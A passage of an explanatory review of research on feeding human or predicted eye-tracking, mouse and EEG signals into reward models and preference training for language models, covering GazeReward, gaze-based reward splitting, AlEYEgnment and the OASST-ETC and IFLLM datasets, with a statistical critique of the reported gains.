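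None of the people in these corpora were reading chatbot answers or judging which was better. This could matter because Malmaud and colleagues found that people who have a question in mind divide their reading time differently. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues acknowledge that the corpora are small and not tailored to the task.

Predicted gaze mostly separates content words from function words. *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025), which uses predicted gaze in policy training, averaged the predictions for each part of speech over a collection of chatbot prompts. Verbs averaged 0.27 and nouns 0.23, compared with 0.04 for words such as "the" and 0.01 for "to".

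### From reading times to reward scores

The gaze predictor receives the same prompt and answer as the reward model, and its parameters stay fixed throughout. The reward model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers with 4,096 entries in Llama 3 8B. GazeReward uses only one, two or five gaze measures per token, such as reading time, so a small network called the projector expands them into 128 values and then into a list as long as an embedding.

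The projector has about 0.53 million parameters and trains jointly with the reward model on the preference pairs, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The two learn to use the gaze measures in whatever way best predicts the raters' choices, with no preset rule about whether a long reading time is a good or a bad sign.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried two ways of combining gaze with text. One, GazeConcat, places the gaze embeddings, with a special marker on either side, in front of the text embeddings. This roughly doubles the length of the input, and the reward model has to learn which gaze embedding belongs to which word.

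GazeAdd adds each gaze embedding to the embedding of its own token, entry by entry. The input stays the same length, but the gaze predictor and the reward model usually split text into different tokens, so the predicted values have to be mapped from one set of tokens to the other. For example, Huang and Hollenstein's predictor splits "astrophotography" into three tokens with predicted values of 11.23, 11.49 and 10.16. The researchers divide the total, 32.88, equally among the reward model's five tokens, giving each 6.58. The software for matching tokens did not work with Mistral 7B, so GazeAdd has no results for that model.

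### Results on two preference datasets

The first dataset, OASST1, comes from OpenAssistant, a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and ranked chatbot conversations. The researchers kept the English ones and, for each prompt, paired the two answers that differed most. This left 6,567 pairs for training and 416 for testing. The second dataset, Nvidia's HelpSteer2, provided 5,938 training pairs and 364 test pairs. In each pair, the chosen answer is the one annotators rated more helpful.

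They built reward models from Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on human preferences. To save memory, they left most of the original parameters unchanged and trained mainly a small set of added ones. They ran every setting three times with different random seeds. The baseline was the same reward model without gaze. The table shows how often each model scored the chosen answer higher, using the best of three sets of gaze measures.

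| Dataset and base model | Text only | GazeConcat | GazeAdd |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 69.5% |
| OASST1, Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | – |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 61.1% | 62.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 58.7% | – |

The researchers tested 30 combinations of dataset, base model, gaze measures and method. All 30 did better than the baseline on average, and the paper marks 15 of these gains as statistically significant. It reports gains as relative percentages, so the rise from 53.3% to 62.4%, which is 9.1 percentage points, appears as 17%. Using all five measures from Li and Rudzicz's predictor was not consistently better than using only first fixation duration and total reading time.

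The HelpSteer2 baselines scored only 53 to 55%, little better than guessing, which left plenty of room for almost any useful addition to improve them.

The baselines did worse still on RewardBench, which the researchers used as a side test for the models trained on OASST1. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The best versions with gaze raised the score from 46.9% to 58.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 50.9% to 58.5% for Llama 3 8B, and from 41.2% to 60.5% for Mistral 7B. Two of the three baselines were below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this to small base models and little training data, which would explain scores close to 50%. But chance would rarely move a score on 2,985 pairs by more than two points, so the Mistral baseline must have learned something that made it favour the worse answers. Reversing its choices would have given 58.8%,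 nearly as good as the version with gaze, so Mistral's reported 46.9% relative gain is a poor guide to what gaze contributed.

### How much 416 test pairs can show

If a model has a true accuracy of *p* and the test consists of *n* randomly drawn pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 2.2 percentage points for the accuracy of 70.2% on 416 OASST1 pairs, and 2.6 points for the 54.7% on 364 HelpSteer2 pairs. Another 416 pairs from OASST1 could easily have given 68% or 72%.

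The gain of 4.3 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct on OASST1 may be more than noise, because both models judged the same test pairs. If they had been tested on separate sets, the standard error of the difference in their scores would have been about 3.2 points, and the gain would be unconvincing. But an unusually hard set of shared pairs lowers both scores, so the noise in the difference comes only from pairs on which the models disagree. Its standard error is roughly the square root of the number of disagreements, divided by the number of test pairs.

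A gain of 4.3 points means the gaze model got about 18 more pairs right. If the two models disagreed on 40 pairs and the gaze model was right on 29 of them, the standard error is 1.5 points, and the gain is nearly three times as large. If they disagreed on 120 pairs and the gaze model was right on 69, the standard error is 2.6 points, and chance is a plausible explanation. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues do not report how often the models disagreed, so readers can't tell which case applies.

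The paper reports a spread between seeds of 0.5 and about 0.3 points for these two results, but that spread measures only the random differences between training runs. All the runs were scored on the same test pairs, so more seeds would not make up for a small test set.

The 70.2% and 62.3% for Llama 3 8B Instruct are also the best results from six settings on the test pairs, so they are biased slightly upward. The average gain across all six was about 3.7 points on OASST1 and 5.7 on HelpSteer2. Accuracy rose for three base models on two datasets, which is better evidence than any single comparison, although results from settings tested on the same pairs are not independent.

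### Spreading reading time over neighbouring words

GazeReward assigns each whole fixation to one word, but readers also see some of the text around it. The perceptual span is the region from which a reader takes in useful information during one fixation. In left-to-right reading, it covers about three to four letters to the left of the point of fixation and 14 to 15 to the right. Letter recognition is best at the point of fixation and declines with distance from it.

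Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, built this into GazeReward. The team, at the South Korean university KAIST, took the total reading times from Huang and Hollenstein's predictor and spread each one over the neighbouring tokens before passing them to the projector. The share that moves from token *j* to token *i* depends on a weight, or kernel:

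$$k_{j \to i} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \begin{cases}\sigma_{\text{left}} & \text{if } i < j\\ \sigma_{\text{right}} & \text{if } i \geq j\end{cases}$$

This is a bell curve centred on token *j*, with a separate width σ for each side. Dividing the weights by their sum ensures that no reading time disappears, and the new value for token *i* is the total of what it receives from all tokens:

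$$g_i = \sum_j T_j \, \frac{k_{j \to i}}{\sum_m k_{j \to m}}$$

where *T<sub>j</sub>* is the predicted reading time of token *j*. Both widths start at 1 and change during training along with the rest of the reward model.

For Llama 3 8B with GazeConcat, the learned widths averaged 0.80 tokens on the left and 3.47 on the right. At these widths, a token in the middle of a long passage keeps about 19% of its reading time, while about 9% goes to tokens on its left and 72% to tokens on its right.

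The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across six seeds. The last two rows are for Llama 3 8B with GazeConcat.

| Setting | GazeReward | GazeReward with spreading |
|---|---|---|
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct, GazeConcat | 68.4% ± 3.9 | 74.7% ± 1.6 |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 69.2% ± 4.9 | 74.8% ± 1.3 |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct, GazeAdd | 70.3% ± 1.3 | 71.9% ± 1.2 |
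| OASST1, Llama 3 8B, GazeAdd | 69.3% ± 0.8 | 71.2% ± 1.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 59.5% ± 3.7 | 62.6% ± 1.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 65.7% ± 2.1 | 74.2% ± 0.5 |

On OASST1, spreading produced large gains where the baseline results varied widely between runs. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues had reported almost the same averages for the two GazeConcat baselines, but their results varied by only 0.4 and 0.6 points over three seeds. A standard deviation of 4.9 suggests that some of the KAIST runs went badly. With GazeAdd, which had a stable baseline, spreading added less than two points. Part of the benefit may therefore be that spreading prevents bad runs. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that without spreading, a high predicted time on a single token can have an outsized effect, and that spreading smooths out errors in the predictions.

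They also suggest that the learned widths reflect something about human attention, since the spread was usually wider on the right. The evidence for this is thin. The right-hand width for Llama 3 8B averaged 3.47, with a standard deviation of 2.13 across seeds. The pattern reversed on HelpSteer2, where the width was 3.18 on the left and 1.85 on the right. Lee and colleagues think the reversal may be because HelpSteer2 has only two answers per prompt, so the pairs differ less than those picked from the extremes of a longer list.

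Their ablation, which changed one part of the method at a time, also counts against the idea. A bell curve with a fixed ratio of 1 to 4 between left and right, like the human span, reached 71.5%. A learned curve with equal widths on both sides, unlike the span of English readers, reached 74.2%, about as good as the 74.8% for separate widths. Learning how far to spread the times mattered more than copying the shape of human vision. The curve with equal widths also matched the attention simulated by OB1-reader, a computer model of reading, almost as closely as the one with separate widths, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.91.

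### Can predicted gaze add anything to the text?

One rater may skim an answer that another reads twice, and recorded gaze would show the difference. Predicted gaze cannot, because it is computed from the text alone. The predictor gives the same reading times whoever the rater is and whichever answer that person chooses. If *g*(text) stands for the predicted gaze, then

$$P(\text{choice} \mid \text{text}, g(\text{text})) = P(\text{choice} \mid \text{text})$$

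A perfect reward model would therefore gain nothing from predicted eye movements. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe the predicted measures as artificial implicit feedback, but these measures use no data on what the raters did while judging.

Predicted gaze is computed from the text and adds no information to it, but it could still help because real reward models are far from perfect. A model trained on 6,567 pairs learns only part of what the text shows about people's preferences, and a good summary of the text can make the rest easier to learn. A word count, for example, could help a model that is bad at counting. The gaze predictor learned from other data, the eye movements of people reading thousands of sentences, so its predictions may help the reward model identify which words readers find difficult or important.

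If this reply is right, predicted gaze should help most when training data are scarce. *Pre-Trained Language Models Augmented with Synthetic Scanpaths for Natural Language Understanding* (Deng, Prasse and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern for BERT, an older Google language model. The system simulates the order in which a reader would look at the words and rearranges BERT's representations to match. This raised the average score on eight language tasks from 60.5 to 62.8 with 200 training examples per task, and from 70.5 to 71.8 with 1,000. With the full training sets, the average was 78.5 with or without the simulated gaze. GazeReward's gains might likewise shrink with more preference pairs.

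Yet the same work suggests the benefit may not depend on human eye-movement data. In a test of judging whether sentences were positive or negative, BERT alone had an F1 of 82.9. Adding the simulated reader raised it to 85.4 when the simulated reader had first learned from the eye movements of 69 people, and to 85.0 when it started from random parameters and learned only from the task. The standard errors were about two points, so these results don't show that the human data helped, and even the gain over BERT is uncertain.

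Huang, Wan and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *Longer Fixations, More Computation*. Two of them, Huang and Hollenstein, also developed one of GazeReward's predictors. The team built recurrent networks that do more computation on words with longer fixations. One version took its fixation times from a predictor trained on human eye-movement data, while another learned its own "fixations" only from predicting the next word. With equal numbers of parameters, the version without human data did better in 14 of 18 comparisons. In the best case its perplexity (lower is better) was 70.5, compared with 75.7 for the version based on human readers and 82.1 for an ordinary network.

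The comparison is somewhat unfair because the human-based times were fixed in advance, while the learned ones could adapt to the task. But a third version, which adapted to the task and also learned to predict human reading times, scored 73.1, so the human data did not help there either. The human data did help in the simplest networks, where the human-based times beat the learned ones by 10 to 20 points.

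The results on UltraFeedback fit the idea that predicted gaze works as a summary of the text. The dataset's preference labels come from GPT-4, which has no eye movements, yet spreading the reading times raised accuracy most on this dataset.

### The control that would decide

Besides gaze, GazeReward adds the projector's parameters to the reward model and, with GazeConcat, a second set of embeddings as long as the text, which lets the model do more computation. To test whether the reading times themselves help, researchers would keep these additions and replace only the times.

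| Replacement for the predicted times | What it would mean if accuracy stayed the same |
|---|---|
| The same constant for every token | The gain comes from the added parameters and the longer input |
| Random numbers with the same mean and spread | Any input of this kind helps, perhaps because noise reduces overfitting |
| The predicted times, shuffled among the tokens of an answer | It doesn't matter which words readers would look at longest |
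| Word length and frequency | Simple properties of the text are enough, without any eye tracking |

Neither paper reports any of these tests in its main text or appendices. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compare GazeReward only with a model that has no gaze input. Lee and colleagues compare their version with the original GazeReward, and their results show that spreading the predicted times is better than not spreading them. They include no text-only model, so their results don't show that either method is better than leaving the times out. Their ablation changes the kernel's shape but always starts from the predicted times.

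Accuracy improved as spreading made the features less specific to individual words, which makes the constant-value test more important. A wider kernel makes the values of neighbouring tokens more alike, and an extremely wide one would give nearly every token in a passage the same value. Spreading may have helped because readers take in several words at once, or because the reward model's accuracy never depended on which word a reader would dwell on.

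Earlier experiments suggest that a substitute for the predicted reading times would produce much of the same gain. In Malmaud and colleagues' tests, a similarity score computed from the text brought most of the gain that real reading times did. GazeReward was not tested with a constant in place of the reading times, but its code is public and each training run took 20 to 50 hours on a single graphics processor, so three such runs would need at most 150 hours.

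## Using gaze to train the language model itself

GazeReward measured how accurately a reward model predicts raters' choices. A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model, because the language model trained with it can still exploit its remaining errors. A few researchers have therefore used gaze to train the language model itself, or to steer it as it generates answers.

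### Splitting one reward over many words

In standard RLHF, the reward model gives a finished answer a single score. If a 200-token answer scores well, the score doesn't identify which of the 200 token choices were responsible. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and PPO needs many answers to solve it.

Galliamov and colleagues, who published their work at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025, use predicted gaze to spread the score over the answer. They reason that people look longest at the words that matter most to their judgement. If *R* is the score of the whole answer and *t<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted total reading time of token *i*, that token receives

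$$r_i = R \, \frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}$$

Suppose an answer has three tokens with predicted reading times of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward of 1. The exponentials of the reading times are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so the tokens receive 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 of the reward. If the reward were −1, they would receive the same shares of the penalty.

The exponential makes the split depend heavily on the scale of the predictions. At the scale of the researchers' averages for parts of speech (0.27 for verbs and 0.01 for "to"), a verb would receive only 1.3 times as much reward as "to". If the values were ten times larger, the verb would receive about 13 times as much. The paper doesn't give the scale used in training.

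The researchers tested this method with PPO on two policies of about 7 billion parameters. One was an open reproduction of LLaMA, trained on prompts from HH-RLHF, and the other was Mistral 7B, trained on prompts from OASST2, a later release of the OpenAssistant conversations. They also trained policies against a version of the GazeReward reward model without splitting its scores. They evaluated the results with a separate reward model that no policy had been trained against. The table gives averages over three runs and measures quality as the gain in the separate model's score since the start of training.

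| Policy and method | Steps to convergence | Final quality |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, ordinary PPO | 41.4 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |
| LLaMA, reward model with gaze | 28.3 | 1.19 ± 0.10 |
| LLaMA, reward split by gaze | 22.3 | 1.22 ± 0.12 |
| Mistral, ordinary PPO | 53.4 | 1.21 ± 0.15 |
| Mistral, reward model with gaze | 29.2 | 1.10 ± 0.31 |
| Mistral, reward split by gaze | 30.6 | 1.16 ± 0.25 |

Both methods cut the number of steps by roughly a third to a half. With GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, training was about 1.3 times faster. Final quality was slightly higher with gaze for LLaMA and slightly lower for Mistral, but these differences were similar to or smaller than the variation between runs. Galliamov and colleagues conclude that gaze mainly speeds up training.

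Faster training would still be useful because it saves computation. The gaze predictors are small, so they add little computation of their own. But the reward model with gaze reduces computation by less than it reduces training steps, because its input is about twice as long. It is also unclear why that model speeds up training. Its scores may be more spread out, which would give the reward more weight relative to the same drift penalty. The paper doesn't compare the spread of the scores or define convergence.

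The judge is also a weak substitute for human judgment. On HH-RLHF, its choices match the raters' 69% of the time, and nobody read the policies' answers to check whether they had improved.

### Whether the split needs gaze

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of splitting the reward, without using any human data. Each token's share is its attention weight in the reward model's last layer, which determines how much the token contributes to the final score. Chan, Sun and colleagues also proved that the split leaves the best possible policy unchanged. The shares of each answer add up to its original score, so the answers with the highest total reward stay the same. The same reasoning applies when gaze sets the shares, which may be why final quality hardly changed.

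Chan and colleagues included a control in which every token got an equal share of the reward, which the gaze experiments lack. The table shows the average reward during training, which is higher when a policy learns faster.

| Task | One reward at the end | Even split | Split by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |

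For chatbot answers, the even split achieved 86% of the gain. This task most resembles the LLaMA experiment with gaze because it used a model from the same 7-billion-parameter family and part of the same Anthropic dataset. Much of the speed-up from gaze could therefore come from giving the policy some reward at every token, whatever the shares. On film reviews, however, an even split did worse than a single reward, while the split by attention did much better, so the choice of shares can matter.

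Even if the shares matter, a simple rule might replace the gaze predictor. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that their method works because it gives more reward to words that carry information. Dividing the reward by part of speech would do that too, since predicted gaze mostly separates content words from function words. The researchers did not test a split that favours content words in this way.

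A trained gaze predictor may add fairly little to what word length and frequency already predict. In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) trained a version of GPT-2 to predict how long people look at each word on first reading. It explained 35.5% of the variation in reading times on new texts, compared with 31.4% for a linear regression on word length and frequency alone. Galliamov and colleagues used a different predictor and reading measure, so the difference may not be the same for theirs.

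Another weakness of using gaze to assign credit is that reading times are never negative, so every token in an answer with a positive score gets a positive share, including any mistakes. If a good answer contains a wrong name that is long and rare, the predictor will probably give the name a long reading time and so a large share of the reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights have the same problem.

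*RED* (2024) describes a way to split the reward that avoids this. Each token receives the change in the reward model's score when that token is added to the text. If the score is 0 for the prompt alone and 0.3, 0.1 and 1.0 after the first, second and third tokens, the tokens receive 0.3, −0.2 and 0.9. The second token gets a penalty even though the answer as a whole scored well. This method needs neither gaze data nor a new reward model, but a reward model trained on complete answers may score unfinished ones inaccurately.

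### Gaze as a weight in DPO

In *AlEYEgnment*, Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025) added recorded eye movements to DPO to recover how strong a preference is, which was also the aim of the researchers who studied decision times. The task was judging grammar. Readers tend to slow down and look back when they meet an error, and a serious error disrupts reading sooner and more strongly than a mild one.

The recordings came from the CoLAGaze corpus, which contains 153 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, taken from CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. Forty-two people each read only one sentence from each pair, and the researchers used the data from the 38 whose eye tracker was well calibrated.

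The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to pick the grammatical sentence from each pair, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \, \cos(h_1, h_0) \, \lVert g_1 - g_0 \rVert$$

Here *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>0</sub> are the model's internal representations of the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence, averaged over their tokens. The cosine measures how similar they are, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. The vectors *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>0</sub> contain measures of how a person read each sentence, such as counts of fixations and regressions, and total reading time. The last factor is the distance between these vectors, and α sets the weight of the whole term.

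The recorded gaze doesn't change during training, so the model can lower the extra term only by making the two representations less similar. The gaze distance determines how strongly the loss pushes them apart. With a cosine of 0.9, a gaze distance of 3 gives a term of 2.7 before weighting by α, and a distance of 1 gives 0.9, so the push is three times as strong for the first pair. The distance would be the same if the two sentences swapped places, so it doesn't indicate which sentence is better or where the error is. The model learns which sentence is better entirely from the CoLA labels.

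The distance is also a noisy measure of how serious an error is. Nobody read both sentences of a pair, so each comparison is between two different people, and a slow reader and a fast one can differ greatly even when the error affects neither. The researchers drew 20 random pairings of readers for each pair of sentences and treated each pairing as a separate training example.

They tested the models on other CoLA sentences, without gaze data. Some were similar to the training sentences, and others came from different kinds of sources.

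| Training | Accuracy, similar sentences | Accuracy, different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Mistral) | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| DPO without the extra term | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| DPO with the similarity term but no gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| DPO with gaze, individual readers | 80.2% | 79.3% |
| DPO with gaze, averaged over readers | 79.8% | 78.2% |
| DPO with fixation and saccade counts only, averaged over readers | 76.2% | 73.1% |
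| The same, plus synthetic gaze for 30 more pairs | 76.2% | 73.5% |

Ordinary DPO made the model worse, probably because it overfitted on so few pairs. Pushing all pairs apart equally recovered most of the loss, and weighting the push by gaze raised accuracy by a further 4 to 6 percentage points. Comparing gaze weighting with equal pushing gives better evidence for gaze than comparing it with ordinary DPO alone. But multiplying by the gaze distance also changes the average strength of the push, and a stronger push might help even without gaze data. Bondar and colleagues do not report a test with the distances shuffled among the sentence pairs, which would keep the average strength but remove the link to how people read each sentence.

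Counts of fixations and saccades brought accuracy on similar sentences to 79.5% when the gaze data came from individual readers, but only 76.2% when the data were averaged over 38 people, the same as without gaze. Averaging should reduce the differences between readers and make the effect of the errors clearer. However, it probably also makes the distances smaller, which weakens their effect on training, and it leaves one gaze comparison per pair instead of 20. Either the smaller distances or the fewer comparisons could explain the drop.

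The synthetic gaze came from Eyettention, a model that predicts the order in which a reader will look at the words but not how long they will look at each one. Adding it made almost no difference. The test was small, so it provides little evidence about whether more synthetic gaze data would help.

### Preference pairs from gaze and brain recordings

Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, used gaze at an earlier stage, to create the preference pairs. They wanted a language model to write text with a chosen sentiment, such as positive film reviews. According to the review by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, their method builds on sentiment classifiers like that of Deng and colleagues, which process words in a simulated reading order, in this case generated by Eyettention. Such a classifier can rank texts by how positive they are, and the higher-ranked text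 becomes the chosen answer in a pair for DPO.

Kiegeland and colleagues conclude that eye-tracking feedback can be a valuable signal for tuning language models. But a classifier that uses gaze also learns from sentiment labels that people gave deliberately, and Deng and colleagues' simulated reader helped about as much without human eye-movement data, so the rankings may owe more to the labels than to gaze.

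In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) took a similar approach with EEG and controlled for this problem. Using the recordings for 400 film-review sentences in the ZuCo corpus, they trained a model to score positive sentences above neutral and negative ones, then used its scores to choose the preferred text in each pair for DPO. With Llama 3 8B, the scoring model ranked 79.3% of pairs correctly from text alone, 82.9% from text and EEG, and 75.4% when random noise replaced the EEG. The gain from EEG therefore didn't come just from a longer input or extra parameters, a possibility that remains open for GazeReward.

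They then trained GPT-2 on 506 pairs labelled this way. The model wrote positive reviews roughly as well as a version trained on people's explicit ratings of the same pairs. But the readers' task was to work out the sentiment of each sentence, and "preferred" meant only that the sentence was more positive. The EEG may have helped show what readers thought a review was saying, which is different from whether they liked how it was written.

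### Steering text as the model writes

Gaze can also influence a language model's output without any further training. Säuberli and colleagues used their gaze predictor to make stories easier or harder to read. Whenever the language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, was about to add a token, the predictor estimated the reading time of each of the eight most probable continuations. The program then ranked them by

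$$\text{total score} = \log p(\text{text}) + w \times \text{predicted reading time}$$

where *w* is a weight chosen by the user. Suppose one continuation has a log-probability of −1.0 and a predicted time of 0.8, and another has −1.5 and 0.2. (The times are on a standardised scale.) With *w* at 0, the first wins. With *w* at −2, the first scores −2.6 and the second −1.9, so the program prefers the one that is quicker to read.

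Twenty-four people, half of them native speakers of English, then read such stories while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. This was a more direct test than those described so far, because it measured how people reacted to the model's output. The participants' reading times changed in the intended direction, although it was easier to slow them down than to speed them up. They also rated the stories as harder when the weight was positive.

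Most of the effect came from vocabulary. With the weight at +2, the model described a girl who always comes second as "the perpetual bridesmaid", while at −2 it wrote more plainly that she "had come in second place". When the researchers accounted for word length and for how many people know each word, gaze guidance no longer had a significant effect on native speakers' reading times. For non-native speakers, an effect remained only when the text was made harder. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) also suggests that reading times depend largely on local features of a text, since n-gram models predict each word from only the few words before it.

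Weights above about 3 or below about −3 often made the stories repetitive. At those weights, the gaze predictor outweighed the language model, much as a reward model can when the drift penalty is too weak.

When writers pause and look back at their earlier text, their fixations may hint at what they want to say next. In *EyeLLM*, Singh, Torrance and Chukharev (2025) used these fixations to help a language model suggest a more suitable continuation.

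### Gaze in reasoning about images

For questions about images, gaze can show which evidence a person consulted. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, recorded 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched busy pictures. A large model turned most of these recordings into written reasoning that pointed to places in the image, and a smaller vision-language model, which takes both images and text, learned to imitate that reasoning. When the reasoning had to cover every fixation, the smaller model's accuracy was 55.9%, no better than with fixations from other trials (55.8%). When the large model could skip fixations and add places of its own, the smaller model's accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 64.2% for reasoning written without gaze.

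After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the models trained with and without gaze both reached 68.8% accuracy. The model trained with gaze still pointed to the right part of the image more often, 84.1% of the time compared with 79.8%. Training with gaze thus had a lasting effect on where the model located evidence, but not on its accuracy.

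## Recording people's eyes and mouse as they read chatbot answers

In the experiments described so far, gaze data mostly came from people reading novels, news or film reviews, or from models trained on such data. Two datasets, OASST-ETC and IFLLM, instead contain recordings of people reading chatbot answers and deciding which they prefer. OASST-ETC was recorded with an eye tracker in a laboratory, and IFLLM with people's own webcams and mice, which is closer to what a chatbot company could collect from its users.

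### Reading answers in a laboratory

In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 24 people, all with at least a master's degree taught in English. The texts were 360 prompts from OASST1, each with the two answers that OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked furthest apart. Lopez-Cardona also led the work on GazeReward.

Each person judged the answers to 30 prompts and could skip up to 15 others that they knew too little about. The two answers to each prompt appeared one at a time. People rated each one, then chose between them. The eye tracker took 60 measurements a second. Before each answer, people looked at a cross, which helped the researchers correct errors in the recorded gaze positions.

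People spent slightly longer per word on the rejected answers. Total reading time, first fixation duration and the number of fixations were all higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the rejected answer took longer per word in fewer than six pairs out of ten. Length could explain some of the difference, because the preferred answers contained more words and people may read the later parts of a long answer faster.

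The bigger problem is that the "preferred" labels come from OASST1 rather than from the readers themselves. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept these labels because a developer would train on them, but their readers agreed with them only 58% of the time. The comparison therefore shows how people read answers that other people had ranked low, and in many cases the reader liked the "rejected" answer better. Sorting the recordings by each reader's own choice would better test whether gaze reveals preference.

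The researchers repeated the comparison with predicted gaze from Li and Rudzicz's model, one of the two predictors in GazeReward. Predicted total reading time was also longer for rejected answers, but by only 0.12 standard deviations, and the predicted number of fixations did not differ significantly. For the 107 pairs that three people had annotated, no predicted measure differed significantly, while all three recorded measures did. Any difference in predicted gaze must come from the wording, and some of the difference in recorded gaze probably does too.

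The researchers also compared reading times with attention weights, which measure how much a language model draws on each word. Attention in BERT and similar models, which process a whole text at once, matched reading times better than attention in models that generate text. Training on human preferences did not consistently improve the match. The original Llama 3.1 generally matched reading times better than its chatbot version or a reward model built on it. Reward models matched reading times better when given the prompt along with the answer. These correlations don't show whether recorded gaze would improve a reward model, and the researchers did not train one on it.

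### Uncovering text with the mouse

A mouse can partly replace an eye tracker if people have to use it to reveal the text. For the PreferRead dataset, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025, *Tracing How Annotators Think*) blurred 1,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, and people moved the pointer over the text to uncover a little at a time. The researchers recruited 300 people online, and three judged each pair.

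People went back to the prompt or an answer in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they chose in 38% of cases and the one they rejected in 25%. They also skipped more of the rejected answer, especially towards the end, which suggests they often made up their minds before finishing it.

Pairs of people who disagreed had read more slowly than pairs who agreed (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315) and were more likely to have gone back and forth between the answers. These differences are small, but they suggest that reading time per word may help identify close decisions, even though total annotation time did not in the *ResponseRank* experiment.

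de Langis and colleagues propose using such records in reward models but did not test this. Their method also changes how people read, and some participants complained that it slowed them down. On an ordinary page the pointer can stay still while the eyes move, so a developer would learn less from it.

### IFLLM: webcams and ordinary mice

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, by Chang, Gomez and colleagues, introduced IFLLM (Implicit Feedback for Large Language Models) in June 2026. The researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker picked topics from a list of Wikipedia titles chosen to be familiar by name but not well known. For each topic, the worker asked a chatbot at least three questions and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation.

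In some tasks the worker saw one answer to each question, and in others two answers side by side. The answers came from DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Workers rated every answer from 1 to 5. They also chose between the two answers or, if there was only one, between it and the previous answer. About ten times a second, the website recorded the position of the pointer and an estimate of where the worker was looking.

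The researchers kept 59 of 83 workers after checking how much of the answers each had looked at and whether they could summarise the conversation. The dataset contains 1,336 interactions, 695 of them with two answers. Just 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks.

The website encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking. Chatbot users get no such instruction, so their mouse movements may reveal less about what they read.

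### What a webcam can measure

The gaze estimates came from WebGazer, free software that runs in a web browser. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested it on 101 people using their own computers. Its estimates were off by an average of 4.5 cm soon after calibration and 6.2 cm after a game in which people moved their heads. Laboratory trackers can have errors of about half a degree, or roughly half a centimetre at a viewing distance of 60 cm. Belopolsky and Perdreau founded a company that makes a competing tracker, but *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) reports a similar median error for WebGazer of 3.7 degrees, or about 4 cm at that distance.

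If lines of text are 1 cm apart, an error of 4.5 cm can put a reader's gaze four lines too high or too low. WebGazer can often show which of two side-by-side answers someone is reading, and roughly how far down, but not which word. It therefore cannot provide word-level measures such as first fixation duration, even though the researchers used large type and wide line spacing to reduce the problem.

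WebGazer's gaze estimates also partly depend on the mouse. Papoutsaki, Daskalova and colleagues explain in *WebGazer* that the software assumes people look at the pointer when they click. It keeps adjusting its estimates using clicks and pointer movements. Brown University's *WebGazer.js* page still lists this feature for the current version. If it was active while the IFLLM workers read, it may have pulled the gaze estimates towards the pointer and made the two signals look more alike than they were.

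### How the workers read

On average, workers paid most attention to the beginning of an answer. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then went back over them. With long answers, they spent more of their time on the early part. When two answers appeared side by side, workers read the left one faster than the right one.

Gaze and mouse positions correlated only weakly for short answers but strongly for medium and long ones. Scrolling probably explains the difference. A long answer didn't fit in its box, so workers had to put the pointer over the box to read the rest, whereas they could leave the mouse anywhere while reading a short answer because all of it was visible.

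People differed widely around these averages. Some workers read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and others hardly read the answer at all. The same person could read differently from one question to the next. A fixed rule such as "more time means a better answer" would therefore often fail.

### Predicting which answer a worker preferred

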